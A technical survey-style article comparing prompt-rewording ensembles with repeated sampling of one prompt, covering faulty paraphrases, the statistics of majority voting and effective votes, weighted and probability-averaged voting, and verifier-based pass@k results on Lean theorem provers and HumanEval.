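Even after three filters (the third removed near-copies), roughly one GSM8K rewording in 13 may have been faulty. If errors occur independently, an ensemble of eight such wordings has a 47% chance of containing at least one faulty wording. Drift in meaning at that rate could explain the whole drop in average GSM8K accuracy after rewording, which was at most 6.4 points. Zhou et al. and Kozodoi et al. describe no comparable filter in their ensembles, so their drift rates could be higher.

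When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K versions that a second model judge also accepted, agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. However, the average number of versions per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini.

The researchers conclude that stricter filtering leaves their findings unchanged, but this holds only for the weaker models. With GPT-5 as a second judge, GPT-3.5's grade for the original wording still differed from the majority grade on about 12.7% of questions. That share fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1. These drops amount to only about a dozen questions each, but they suggest that faulty rewordings caused a good part of the strongest models' apparent instability on these problems.

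### Rewordings that are too alike

A rewording can also be too close to the original to be useful. Kozodoi and colleagues show an economics question whose entire text is "Tariffs and quotas", followed by four options. The first of the model's four rewordings only added a colon, so a vote from this version is little more than another sample from the original wording.

Raj, Gupta and colleagues had the same problem in their earlier work, where three language models and a two-step filter produced paraphrases that were not diverse enough. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), they switched to one rule per paraphrase: use synonyms, change the word forms, change the sentence structure or change the conjunctions. Faghih and colleagues instead discarded any version if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter of the two.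 That filter would have removed the version with the colon. But each additional change made for variety gives the model another chance to alter the meaning.

### Misreadings that carry over

A model has to interpret a question before rewording it, so it can repeat the same misreading in every version. If it takes Nina's 3 pens to be the total for all her friends, it may write "gives away 3 pens" in one version and "parts with 3 of them" in another. The answers would then agree on 29, and their agreement would look like evidence for a wrong answer. Asking for all versions in one call may make this more likely, because they can all be based on one interpretation. A model that checks its own rewordings, as GPT-4.1-mini did, may also miss the error. Character noise and formal rules avoid the problem because neither depends on how a model reads the question.

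Rewording the tariffs question corrected only some of the model's answers. The correct option was that tariffs and quotas lower the amount of a product sold domestically, but the model answered the original wording with the option that they raise it. It made the same error on the version with the colon and on one that asked which statement describes the effects of tariffs and quotas. It answered correctly on the two versions that mentioned domestic sales. Kozodoi and colleagues report a vote of three to two for the correct option, but the answers they list, including the one to the original wording, add up to three to two for the wrong one.

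### Clarifications and new instructions

The two successful versions of the tariffs question also state that it is about domestic sales, which a reader of the original has to work out from the options. This is closer to clarification than to rewording. Clarification is the purpose of Rephrase and Respond, a method that Deng and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Kozodoi and colleagues describe it, the model rephrases the question once to make it clearer, with no vote over several versions.

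Rewording and clarification can be hard to separate. One of Zhou and colleagues' problems says that Jenna has 4 roommates and asks what each will pay per year if they split a monthly bill of $100 equally. The expected answer is $240, because Jenna pays too, but GPT-3.5-turbo usually divided by four and answered $300. When the problem said that Jenna shares an apartment with 4 other people, the solve rate rose from 15% to 95%. The new version can be used in an ensemble because it has the same answer, but it also makes it clearer that five people live there. Clarification becomes drift when the added detail is wrong. In one of Wahle's examples, replacing "club" with "nightclub" changes the meaning if the speaker meant another kind of club, such as a sports club.

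Faghih and colleagues tried a method in which the model also gives a single answer. It wrote several paraphrases of a question, then answered once with the paraphrases still in its context. On SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but some of those six also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. It declined to answer far less often, and a smaller share of its attempts were right.

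Adding an instruction such as "First work out how many pens Nina gives away" to Nina's problem leaves the facts unchanged but tells the model how to solve it. In their tests without worked examples, Zhou and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every wording. Kozodoi and colleagues used the same answering prompt for all their methods. If the instructions had varied along with the wording, neither team could have told which of the two changed the solve rate.

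## Majority voting over one wording and over many

Even if every rewording has the same correct answer, the model's most frequent answer may differ between rewordings. Whether pooling votes across rewordings helps depends on which answer wins as the number of calls grows and how quickly the vote settles on it.

### Where each vote ends up

Let $p_j(a)$ be the probability that one random answer to wording j is a, where wording 0 is the original. When the original wording is sampled N times, the share of answers equal to a approaches $p_0(a)$ as N grows, so the vote settles on the most likely answer, the one with the largest $p_0(a)$. If that answer is wrong, more samples only make the vote more likely to return it. *PETS* (2026) measures how often a vote on a limited budget agrees with the vote on an infinite one, which shows how far the sampling has converged but not whether the answer is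 right.

Majority voting can converge slowly when two answers are nearly tied. *CITE* (2026) develops a statistical test that certifies an answer as the model's most common one. In one setting, it certified the most common answer about 72% of the time with a budget of 64 samples and 78% with 128.

In a reformulation ensemble, the share of answer a approaches its average over the wordings:

$$\bar p(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(a)$$

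If K grows as well, the share approaches the average over all the wordings the rewording procedure can produce. The vote then picks the answer with the largest average share, which need not be the most common answer to any single wording. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time on each of two wordings. It gives a wrong answer X 45% of the time on the first wording and a different wrong answer Y 45% of the time on the second, and its other answers are scattered widely. With enough samples, voting on either wording alone picks the wrong answer. When the answers to both wordings are pooled, the right answer has 40% and X and Y have about 23% each, so the vote picks the right answer.

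This works only because the leading wrong answers differ. If the model misreads both wordings in the same way, the same wrong answer leads on both and pooling changes nothing. Pooling also needs at least three possible answers to help, because with two, the right answer can't average more than 50% unless it exceeds 50% on some wording.

### How quickly the vote settles

With a limited budget, an answer's share of the votes varies around its long-run value. To find out by how much, we treat the K wordings as independent random draws from those the procedure could produce. Let $q_j$ be the solve rate of wording j and $\bar q$ the average solve rate.

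1. For a given wording, the M answers are independent. The share of right answers has mean $q_j$ and variance $q_j(1-q_j)/M$.
2. The solve rate also varies between wordings. The total variance for one randomly drawn wording is the variance of the means plus the mean of the variances, $\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/M$. Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the between-wording variance, the variance of $q_j$, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the mean within-wording variance, the average of $q_j(1-q_j)$.
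3. Averaging over K independent wordings divides this by K. Since KM = N, the estimated share $\hat q$ has variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{N}$$

More answers to the same wordings reduce only the second term. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) derive a formula of the same form to estimate how far apart two language models are. They note that for a fixed number of responses, the variance is lowest with one response per prompt, provided that adding prompts takes no extra resources.

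The same result can be expressed as a number of votes. One answer to a randomly drawn wording has variance $\bar q(1-\bar q)$, which equals $\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2$. Let r be the between-wording part of this total, $\sigma_B^2/(\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2)$. It is also the correlation between two votes on the same wording. Substituting it gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{\bar q(1-\bar q)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(M-1)r\bigr)$$

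Without the last factor, this would be the variance of N independent votes. The effective number of votes is therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(M-1)r}$$

With one answer per wording, the effective number of votes is N. When all N answers come from one randomly drawn wording, M equals N and the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Answers to the same wording are correlated only because the wording is chosen at random, and they are independent once it is fixed.

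### Nine votes in two cases

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each wording has a solve rate of 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. The average solve rate is 0.6, the between-wording variance is 0.09, and the within-wording variance averages 0.15. The between-wording share of the total variance is therefore r = 0.09/0.24 = 0.375, and nine answers to one wording are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.375) = 2.25 independent votes.

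A vote of nine succeeds if at least five answers are right. When all nine answers come from the same wording, this happens 99.9% of the time if the wording's solve rate is 0.9 and 9.9% of the time if it is 0.3, or 55% on average. When each answer comes from a newly drawn wording, each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the vote succeeds 73% of the time. The table compares this with a second case, in which the solve rates are 0.7 and 0.1.

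| How the calls are spent | Effective votes | Success with rates 0.9 or 0.3 | Success with rates 0.7 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to a random wording | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Nine answers to one random wording | 2.25 | 55% | 45% |
| Three answers to each of three wordings | 5.1 | 68% | 32% |
| One answer to each of nine wordings | 9 | 73% | 27% |

The effective number of votes is the same in both cases, but going from one wording to nine raises accuracy by 18 points in the first case and lowers it by 18 in the second. A larger effective number of votes makes the majority more likely to be right when the average solve rate is 0.6 and more likely to be wrong when it is 0.4.

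In the first case, nine answers to one random wording also do worse than a single answer, because voting raises success on a 0.9 wording by 10 points but lowers it on a 0.3 wording by 20. Treating the nine answers as 2.25 independent votes would have led to an expected success rate of 60% to 65%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns against this shortcut when discussing tests built from families of paraphrased prompts. The effective number of votes describes the variance, and putting it into a formula for independent votes gives only an approximation.

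These figures apply when the wording used for resampling is drawn at random, but a user starts with a particular wording. If that wording has a solve rate of 0.9, resampling it succeeds 99.9% of the time, and switching to nine random rewordings lowers success to 73%. If it has a solve rate of 0.3, switching raises success from 9.9% to 73%. Resampling is better if the user's wording has the 0.9 solve rate more than about 70% of the time.

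With two possible answers and a large budget, the conditions are as follows:

- If the average solve rate is above 50%, the ensemble ends up right. Resampling ends up right only if the original wording's own solve rate is above 50%.
- If the average solve rate is below 50%, the ensemble ends up wrong. Resampling still ends up right if the original wording's solve rate is above 50%.

With a small budget, spreading calls across wordings can do worse than resampling one random wording, even when the average solve rate is above 50%. Suppose nine wordings in ten have a solve rate of 0.6 and the tenth has lost a necessary fact, so its solve rate is 0 and the average is 0.54. A majority vote over nine answers from nine wordings is correct 60% of the time. A vote over nine answers to one random wording is correct 66% of the time, because most draws avoid the faulty wording. Spreading catches up when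 both methods get about 250 answers.

With more than two possible answers, the right answer needs only to be more common than each wrong one. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with four options, a solve rate of 0.5 and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three. Among samples that give either the right answer or one particular wrong option, 75% are right. An answer with more than half the votes always wins, so the two-answer calculation gives a lower bound on the success rate of a plurality vote.

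### Correlation across questions

Researchers often apply the same formula to self-consistency, but with a different correlation. Yu and colleagues calculate the effective number of answers as N/(1 + (N − 1)c) for N answers to one prompt, where c is the correlation between the correctness of two answers across a whole set of questions. The effective number can't exceed 1/c. For three model families on the GSM8K word problems, 32 answers gave an effective number that was 96–98% of this limit.

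Other researchers report similarly low ceilings. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether a response matched a reference answer, ten times per item. On a balanced set of items, the correlation between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine different models. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies it to 21 combinations of model and prompt for labelling products and finds them worth about 2.6 votes. In that study, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new prompt added less than a new family did.

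These correlations don't show that repeated answers to one question depend on each other. As Yu and colleagues explain, a model's answers to a given problem under the same prompt are independent draws. The correlation appears because some problems are easier than others. If the first answer to an unknown problem is right, the problem is probably easy and the second answer is probably right too. (The negative correlations for single contest problems that Nitarach (2026) reports in *Model Capability Dominates* are an artefact, since the estimator gives −1/(N − 1) for any split vote.)

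In contrast, r compares wordings of the same question. Suppose half the questions have a solve rate of 0.9 on every wording and the other half 0.3 on every wording. Then c is 0.375, the same value as r in the nine-vote example, but r is 0. A majority vote over nine answers is correct 55% of the time on average, whether the answers come from one wording or nine. A high correlation across questions is therefore not evidence that rewording would help.

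Yu and colleagues found that varying the prompt template reduced the correlation across questions in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average. A lower correlation raises the maximum number of effective votes, but more effective votes can also mean lower accuracy, as the case with rates of 0.7 and 0.1 shows.

### Why two votes are worth one

A majority vote over two answers, with ties broken at random, has the same effect as picking one of the two at random. If the answers agree, both methods return the shared answer, and if they differ, both return one of them at random. The expected accuracy is therefore the average of the two solve rates, $(q_1+q_2)/2$, which is q for two calls to the same wording. This holds however many possible answers the question has, and even if the two answers are correlated.

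A second call shows whether the two answers agree, but it doesn't improve the vote. If the second answer comes from a reworded question, the vote's accuracy is the average of the two wordings' solve rates, so it falls when the original wording was the better one.

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) extends the result to larger even numbers of votes when there are only two possible answers. Four votes are as accurate as three, and six are as accurate as five. This doesn't hold for open questions. If the right answer has a 40% chance and no wrong answer ever repeats, voting picks the right answer 50% of the time with three votes and 61% with four.

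The third vote is the first that can help when there are two possible answers. Adding two votes to a first one changes the result only if both disagree with it. They correct a wrong first answer with probability $(1-q)q^2$ and overturn a right one with probability $q(1-q)^2$. The gain is the difference:

$$q(1-q)(2q-1)$$

At q = 0.9 this is 7.2 points and at q = 0.3 it is a loss of 8.4 points. It is never more than about 9.6 points in either direction. Liu gives the general formula for going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3:

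$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,\bigl(q(1-q)\bigr)^{n+1}(2q-1)$$

For a single wording with a fixed solve rate, extra votes always raise accuracy if the rate is above 50% and always lower it if the rate is below 50%, by less each time. Over a set of questions, however, accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose half the questions have a solve rate of 0.9 and half 0.45. Accuracy is 67.5% with one vote, 69.9% with five and 68.9% with nine, and it eventually falls towards 50%. The easy questions make almost all their gains in the first few votes, while accuracy on the others keeps falling slowly. Liu cites an earlier test in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions also rose and then fell as the number of votes grew.

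### What two calls per question reveal

Majority voting over two answers can't improve on a single answer, but on questions with known answers, two calls help predict whether voting over three would. Liu's *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses two answers to each question in a validation set. Let q be the probability that a single answer to a given question is right. The share of single answers that are right estimates μ, the average of q over the questions, and the share of pairs with two right answers estimates ν, the average of q². Three-vote accuracy on one question is 3q² − 2q³, so average accuracy over the questions depends on ν and the average of q³. Two calls don't measure the average of q³, but μ and ν limit it to a known range.

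Two rules follow for questions with two possible answers. A majority vote of three is certain to have higher average accuracy than a single vote if, among pairs of answers to the same question, exactly one is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. Going from one vote to three can't change average accuracy by more than half the share of pairs that disagree.

The rules don't always determine whether three votes beat one call. If half the questions have a solve rate of 0.9 and half 0.3, 45% of answer pairs have two right answers, 30% have one and 25% have none. Based on those shares alone, three-vote accuracy could be between 56.3% and 67.5%, compared with 60% for one call. The true figure is 59.4%, a slight loss. Estimating the shares from a limited number of questions adds more uncertainty.

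Liu tested the method with three small models on two yes/no tasks: whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. At a temperature of 0.2, pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on only about 0.6% of examples in the sentence task, and the analysis ruled out a three-vote gain of more than 0.46 points. Voting helped more when sampling was more random. Raising the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on the duplicates task lowered its single-call accuracy but increased its five-vote gain from −0.06 to 2.57 points. Voting can also change which model is more accurate. On the sentence task, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at 0.2 with one call, but 1.04 points more accurate with five.

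The analysis also applies when every call uses a newly drawn wording, with q as the solve rate averaged over wordings. Phi-4-mini was tested this way on held-out examples. The predicted gain from a three-vote majority, based on two calls per example, was at least 0.72 points, and the gain measured with a third call on 1,024 examples was 4.65 points. Both gains are relative to one reworded call, not three calls with a fixed wording.

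Running the two-call test in two versions would get closer to that comparison. In the first version, both calls use the same randomly drawn wording, and in the second, each call draws its own. The share of pairs with two right answers is the average of $q_j^2$ in the first version and the average of $\bar q^2$ in the second, so the difference is the between-wording variance, averaged over the questions. If every question had wordings with solve rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the shares would be 45% and 36%, and the difference would be the 0.09 calculated earlier. The second version would also show whether the average solve rate is high enough for spreading calls over wordings to help.

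### Weighted votes

A plain vote counts every answer equally. Confidence-weighted voting gives the i-th answer a weight $w_i$ and returns the answer with the largest total weight. The weight can be the probability the model assigned to its response. Nitarach uses 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1), where low entropy means the model concentrated its probability on a few tokens at each step. An answer with entropy 0 gets a weight of 11, and one with entropy 1 gets about 1.9.

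As N grows, a weighted vote on one wording converges to the answer with the largest product of frequency and average weight. The right answer can therefore win even when a wrong one is more common, if the model is confident enough when it is right compared with when it is wrong. In practice the gains can be small. Weighting by probability didn't improve Wang and colleagues' results on GSM8K, and in the setting from *CITE* described above, it raised the certification rate by less than half a point.

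Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that both plain and weighted voting can keep failing however large N becomes, even if the weights come from a perfectly accurate measure of quality. Suppose the right answer has a quality of 1 and comes up 20% of the time, while a partly right answer has a quality of 0.5 and comes up 80% of the time. Weighting each answer by its quality gives the right answer 0.2 and the partly right answer 0.4, so the partly right answer wins.

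A ranking model trained on questions with known answers can choose answers more accurately than majority voting. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), such a model chose among answers from Llama 3.1 8B. On factual question sets, it reached an accuracy that plain voting did not match with any number of samples up to 99. This suggests that the answers often contained useful information that voting did not use.

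Weighting votes by confidence adds a risk in a reformulation ensemble. If a faulty rewording is easier than the original question, as in Nina's problem, the model may be more confident in its answers to the rewording, and a weighted vote would give those answers more influence than a plain vote would.

Equal weights are a reasonable default when nothing distinguishes the wordings. Yu and colleagues analyse weighted averages of numerical representations of equally good answers, and find that equal weights are best exactly when every answer has the same total covariance with the whole set, including itself. An ensemble with M answers to each of K interchangeable wordings meets this condition. If some wordings are better than others, unequal weights could improve the result, but the user would have to know which ones are better.

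### Averaging probabilities

For a multiple-choice question, a program can read the model's probability for each option and average these probabilities over the wordings. If the model answers without written reasoning, one call per wording gives the exact $p_j(a)$ for every option, so the within-wording term disappears from the variance, leaving $\sigma_B^2/K$. With one wording, the option with the highest probability is the one that repeated sampling at temperature 1 would eventually settle on, so further calls add information only if they use a new wording.

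Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead, as Xiong and colleagues do, can give a different winner. Suppose option A has probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 on three wordings, and option B has the rest. A wins a plain vote by two to one and has the higher average probability, 0.54 compared with 0.46. But averaging logarithms ranks the options by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.0064 for A and 0.0396 for B. B wins because the one wording on which the model is almost certain outweighs the other two, even if that wording is faulty.

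Written reasoning removes most of the advantage. The probability of an option then depends on the chain of thought before it, and a program can't add up the probabilities over all possible chains. By the end of one chain, the model often gives a single answer a probability close to 1. Averaging such probabilities is therefore nearly the same as counting votes, and it takes many chains to reduce the random error.

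### Free-form answers

All these methods require a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. But two good summaries of a report will hardly ever match word for word, so a plain vote over ten summaries would probably end in a ten-way tie.

Formal answers can also look different but mean the same thing. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes asking models five times to turn a written requirement into a logical formula. "Whenever the door is open, the light is on" can become "always, if open then lit" or the equivalent "always, not open or lit". The researchers therefore group equivalent formulas, then measure agreement as the share of the ten possible pairs whose two formulas are in the same group. If a program finds groups of three, one and one, only three pairs agree, or 30%. If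 all five formulas were equivalent but the program missed this, the true agreement would be 100%.

Weights don't solve this, because a program must group matching answers before it can add up their weights. Averaging probabilities is harder still, because the probability of one meaning is spread over a huge number of possible texts, and a program would have to score every candidate text under every wording. Oyama and colleagues average the probability of a fixed response over ten prompts, but they do so to compare models, not to choose an answer. Another language model can group free-form answers by meaning, but its mistakes affect the vote. If it splits the right answer into two groups, a less common wrong answer can win. If it merges a right answer with a wrong one and that group wins, there is no single answer to return.

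## When a correct answer can be recognised

With a checker, the right answer has to turn up only once, rather than often enough to win a vote. This reverses one of the earlier results, in which half the wordings of a question had a solve rate of 0.7 and half had 0.1. Spreading nine calls over nine random wordings instead of one lowered the success of a majority vote from 45% to 27%. With a checker, the same change raises success from 81% to 99%. The probability that all nine answers are wrong is (0.3⁹ + 0.9⁹)/2, or 19%, when they share one random wording, and 0.6⁹, or 1%, when each has its own.

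### The chance of at least one correct answer

Let $q_j$ again be the solve rate of wording j, with K wordings and M = N/K answers to each.

1. The M answers to wording j all fail with probability $(1-q_j)^{M}$.
2. For a given set of K wordings, all N answers fail with probability $\prod_{j=1}^{K}(1-q_j)^{M}$.
3. The wordings are themselves random, so we average this product over the possible sets and subtract it from 1:

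$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{j=1}^{K}(1-q_j)^{N/K}\right]$$

Olejniczak and colleagues give this formula for their ensembles of rewritten Lean theorems. A rewording that drops a necessary condition has a solve rate of 0, so its factor is 1 and its M calls are wasted.

Suppose there are four calls, and each wording has a solve rate of 0.4 or 0 with equal probability.

| Wordings (K) | Answers per wording (M) | Probability that all four fail | Success |
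|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (0.6⁴ + 1)/2 = 0.565 | 0.435 |
| 2 | 2 | ((0.6² + 1)/2)² = 0.462 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 1 | ((0.6 + 1)/2)⁴ = 0.410 | 0.590 |

The average solve rate is 0.2 in every row. Spreading the calls across wordings helps because all four are then less likely to go to a wording the model can't solve.

### Why more wordings help in theory

Olejniczak and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally if the solve rates of equivalent wordings are independent draws from the same distribution, so that nobody can tell in advance which wording is better. Under that assumption, using more wordings for the same N never lowers the expected success, and raises it whenever the solve rates differ.

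The proof is easiest to follow with two calls. Let f = 1 − q be the probability that one answer to a wording fails. Two answers to the same wording both fail with probability $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, and answers to two independent wordings both fail with probability $(\mathbb{E}[f])^2$. The first probability exceeds the second by the between-wording variance of f, so using a second wording raises the chance of success by exactly that amount. In the example above, the variance is 0.04, and the chance of success with two calls rises from 0.32 to 0.36.

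The same step can be repeated with more calls. If a wording receives M answers and half of them are given to a fresh wording instead, the probability of failure changes from $\mathbb{E}[f^{M}]$ to $(\mathbb{E}[f^{M/2}])^2$, which can't be larger, because $f^{M}$ is the square of $f^{M/2}$. Doubling the number of wordings therefore never makes failure more likely. For other ways of dividing N, the researchers use Hölder's inequality, a general rule about averages of powers.

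The reason is that a failed answer is evidence against the wording. In the example, a first call to a random wording succeeds with probability 0.2. If it fails, the probability that this wording is the solvable kind falls from 50% to 37.5%, so a second call to it succeeds with probability 0.15, while a call to a new wording still succeeds with probability 0.2.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that every call should use a new wording. *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance* (Dalal, Segal and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method, in which a program writes k variants of a task and submits one solution to each.

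### The original wording is not a random one

The theorem compares many random wordings with one random wording. But choosing between rewording and resampling requires comparing the ensemble with the original wording, and models may do better on the original. For example, benchmark questions may appear in the training data in their original form, and rewording can make a clear question clumsy.

In the four-call example, resampling the original wording succeeds 87% of the time if its solve rate is 0.4, and never if its solve rate is 0. Four random rewordings succeed 59% of the time. Resampling is therefore better if the original wording has the 0.4 solve rate on more than about 68% of questions.

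The better method also depends on the number of calls. Suppose the original wording is the solvable kind on 60% of questions and a random rewording is on 50%. Using only the original wording succeeds more often than rewording with one call (24% compared with 20%) and two calls (38% compared with 36%), but less often with three (47% compared with 49%). With four calls, the original wording alone solves 52% of questions, four rewordings solve 59%, and the original plus three rewordings solves 61%. Further rewordings would eventually solve every question, but repeating the original can never solve more than 60%.

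Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a theorem that does use the original prompt as its baseline. Let F(N) be the share of questions still unsolved after N answers, and F(∞) the share that would remain unsolved however many answers one drew. Their result is

$$F_{\text{varied}}(N) - F_{\text{varied}}(\infty) \le \frac{F_{\text{original}}(N) - F_{\text{original}}(\infty)}{1 + C_N}$$

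where $C_N$ grows roughly in proportion to $\mu^2 N/(1+\epsilon)$. Here μ measures how much the logarithm of the failure probability varies between prompts, and ε limits how much worse a varied prompt may be. If one varied prompt received all N calls, its failure rate could be at most 1 + ε times that of the original prompt. Varied prompts can also lower F(∞), because a question that is hopeless in one form may be solvable in another.

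The condition on ε replaces the assumption that all wordings are alike. The researchers treat it as a guideline for choosing variations, and advise checking that a variation doesn't degrade the answers before using it. The proof subtracts terms from $C_N$ that can make it negative when N is small. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage only above some unspecified budget.

### Formal proofs, with and without rewriting

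To test their method, Olejniczak and colleagues started from miniF2F, a set of 488 olympiad-level problems stated in Lean. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 rewrites of each, and the researchers removed by hand those that made a problem needlessly complicated or much simpler. They kept a rewrite only if Lean accepted proofs that it and the original problem implied each other. About 5,700 of more than 7,500 rewrites remained. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of the models under test, supplied the proofs that simple tactics could not find. Rewrites it couldn't handle may therefore have been dropped, which could favour it slightly.

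The researchers compared four ways of spending k attempts, with k set to 8, 32 or 64:

- **Original:** all k attempts go to the original statement.
- **Random rewrite:** all k attempts go to one verified rewrite, picked at random.
- **Verified ensemble:** eight verified rewrites, picked at random, get k/8 attempts each.
- **Online ensemble:** the original and seven rewrites produced on the spot get k/8 attempts each.

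Only the online ensemble is something a user could run on a new theorem. It produces its rewrites in three stages:

1. **Sampling.** A program searches Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, for equations and equivalences that hold without conditions. It applies up to two in a row to each assumption and to the goal, adds the results of some standard simplifications, and discards versions more complex than the original. It then combines the rewritten parts at random into up to 20 statements, and GPT-5.4 converts these from Lean's internal notation into normal theorem text.
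2. **Scoring.** The prover reads each statement, and the program calculates how unexpected the text is to it: the average of −log p over the statement's tokens, where p is the probability the prover gave to each token. A low score means familiar-looking text, which the researchers use as a cheap sign that the prover may do well.
3. **Selection.** The seven statements with the lowest scores join the original.

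The usual pass@k estimate assumes that all answers come from one prompt, so the researchers adapted it. If $c_j$ of the $n_j$ recorded attempts on wording j succeeded, the estimate for the ensemble is

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{K}\binom{n_j-c_j}{k/K}\bigg/\binom{n_j}{k/K}$$

Each factor is the chance that k/K randomly chosen attempts on wording j all failed. The figures for the random rewrite and the verified ensemble are averages over 20,000 random selections of rewrites.

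The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the test half of miniF2F. The three provers are small open models that write a whole proof in one go, without reasoning in ordinary language first.

| Prover | Attempts | Original | Random rewrite | Verified ensemble | Online ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 8 | 51.7 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| | 32 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 56.0 |
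| | 64 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 8 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 49.1 |
| | 32 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 55.5 |
| | 64 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 59.9 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| | 32 | 64.6 | 63.2 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| | 64 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 67.6 |

The theorem's prediction held. The verified ensemble beat a single random rewrite for every prover and budget on both halves of the benchmark, by 2.2 to 6.1 points. Success also rose steadily as the number of rewrites increased from two to four to eight.

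The assumption in Wang, Chen and colleagues' theorem did not hold. A random rewrite did worse than the original in every case, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. On the validation half, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 left 20.5% of problems unsolved after 64 attempts on the original and 24.7% after 64 on a random rewrite. That is 1.2 times as many, so the theorem's ε would have to be at least 0.2.

An ensemble therefore has to overcome this handicap before it can beat resampling, which is easier with a larger budget. The two halves of the benchmark give six combinations of prover and problem set. The verified ensemble beat the original in only one of them with 8 attempts, but in four with 64. This matches the four-call example, where the better starting wording lost its lead as the number of calls grew.

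The online ensemble did less well, beating the original in three of the six combinations with 64 attempts. Its largest gain was from 79.5% to 81.5%, for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the validation half. The researchers had refined the rewriting procedure using this prover on these problems, so the test half is a fairer guide, and the gain there was 0.8 percentage points, or about two problems out of 244.

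On the test half, the online ensemble lowered Goedel-Prover-DPO's score from 59.0% to 57.1% with 64 attempts. With 8 attempts, the prover scored 49.1%, slightly less than when all eight were spent on one random verified rewrite. The verified ensemble also spread its attempts across rewrites, yet it raised the prover's score to 59.9% with 64 attempts. The online rewrites were therefore probably harder for this prover, even though they had passed the familiarity test.

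### Where the original has no advantage

The biggest gain came on Ineq-Comp, a benchmark of ordinary "seed" inequality problems and transformed versions of them, which test whether a prover can handle a change of form. On the transformed problems, the online ensemble raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score from 37.3% to 45.5% with 64 attempts, and from 34.8% to 40.8% with 32. On the seed problems, it lowered the score from 66.7% to 64.7% with 64 attempts.

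We would expect this contrast if provers do better on problems stated in the usual way. Rewriting the seed problems moves attempts away from a form that suits the prover, whereas the transformed problems are already worded awkwardly, so a rewrite is more likely to improve them. Users therefore have more to gain from rewriting a theorem that is stated unusually than one in textbook form.

This explanation doesn't cover every result. Goedel-Prover-DPO improved on both parts of Ineq-Comp, from 44.0% to 46.6% on the seed problems and from 15.3% to 17.0% on the transformed ones. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems, it rose from 14.5% to 16.8%, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rose only from 23.1% to 23.2%.

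Averages like these can hide large changes on single theorems. Olejniczak and colleagues show theorems that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed to prove in all 64 attempts on the original but proved in 8 or even all 16 attempts on a rewrite. They picked these cases to illustrate the method, but the cases show that a theorem can be practically unsolvable for a model in one form and easy in another.

The main tests of the ensembles used only non-reasoning provers, because reasoning provers generate thousands of tokens per proof. A smaller trial used three reasoning provers and up to 32 attempts. On the test half of miniF2F, the online ensemble raised Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B from 71.3% to 74.4% and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B from 77.5% to 78.6%, but lowered DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in its reasoning mode from 75.0% to 74.2%. Reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap between originals and rewrites.

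### Programs that have to pass tests

On HumanEval, the 164 programming problems from the Codex experiments, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared ten answers to reworded versions of each problem with ten answers to the original. The best way of rewording improved pass@10 by 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 8.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are relative gains, so a rise from 80% to 88% would count as 10%. Translating the problems into Chinese and back gave GPT-4o-mini a relative gain of 5.7%.

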